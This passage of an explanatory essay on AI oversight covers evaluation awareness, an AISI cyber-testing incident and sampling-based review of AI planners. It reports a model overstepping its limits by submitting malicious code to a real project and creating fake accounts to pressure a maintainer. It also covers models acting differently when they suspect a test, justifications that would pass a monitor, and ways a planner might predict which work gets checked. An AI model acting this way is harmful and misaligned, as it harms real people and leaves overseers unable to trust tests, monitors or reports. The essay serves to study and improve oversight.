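This experiment measures what models can recognise when asked, not whether they think about it during a task. What models write is a poor guide to whether they do. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of six models showed whether they were handling a test or a real request. Yet in more than 93.9% of the samples, the models wrote nothing to suggest that they suspected a test.

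Anthropic looks for signs that a model's suspicion of being tested affects its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found internal signs that the idea of being tested had shaped a decision by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its behavioural tests, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

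An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows why spot-checking AI systems matters. In July 2026, AISI asked models to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

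AISI (2026) announced its follow-up study in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 tried in 60% of runs. Three later Claude models tried in 1% of runs or fewer, which looks like a great improvement.

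But Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether it would respect its limits) in only 2% of runs, while the later Claude models mentioned this far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the later models had become safer or only better at recognising such tests. Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated that its tools' responses were fabricated, so it may have believed that nobody could be hurt.

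Tests that a model recognises provide weaker statistical evidence about its behaviour. If a model behaves well in all of 100 tests, we can normally be 95% confident that its rate of misbehaviour is below about 3%. If it recognises 90 of the tests and behaves well in them for that reason, only the other ten provide evidence, and the upper limit rises to about 26%.

### Drawing the sample from finished work

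Cut-and-choose suggests a way to avoid part of this problem. The reviewer lets the planner do its normal work, has it commit to the results, and only then draws a sample, instead of inventing test cases. Because every task is real, nothing in it can reveal to a planner that behaves well only when it recognises a test that the reviewer will choose that task. The re-running schemes above work this way, and a reviewer of plans could do the same.

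The planner may still be able to predict which plans will be checked from the type of task, for example if reviewers read every expensive plan and few cheap ones. It can also still save its misconduct for rare cases, and it may know how often reviewers check. Nobody knows whether the risk of being caught would deter an AI system as it may deter a company.

Checking a sample of finished work also comes too late to stop anything the planner does while producing it. A reviewer who saw only the final answers in AISI's cyber tests could have approved a correct answer that a model obtained by attacking an outsider. The reviewer would have to read the record of the model's actions to notice the attack, and preventing it would require stopping the model before it acted.

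The model's explanations can mislead a reviewer of that record. Mythos 5 often justified its attack by arguing that the maintainer was part of the simulation, though the evidence it used didn't support this. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a separate incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably have accepted this kind of reasoning without raising an alarm. Questioning the model directly was no safeguard either. When the researchers added strong evidence that the maintainer was a real person, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm someone, but it continued the attack in every run they observed.
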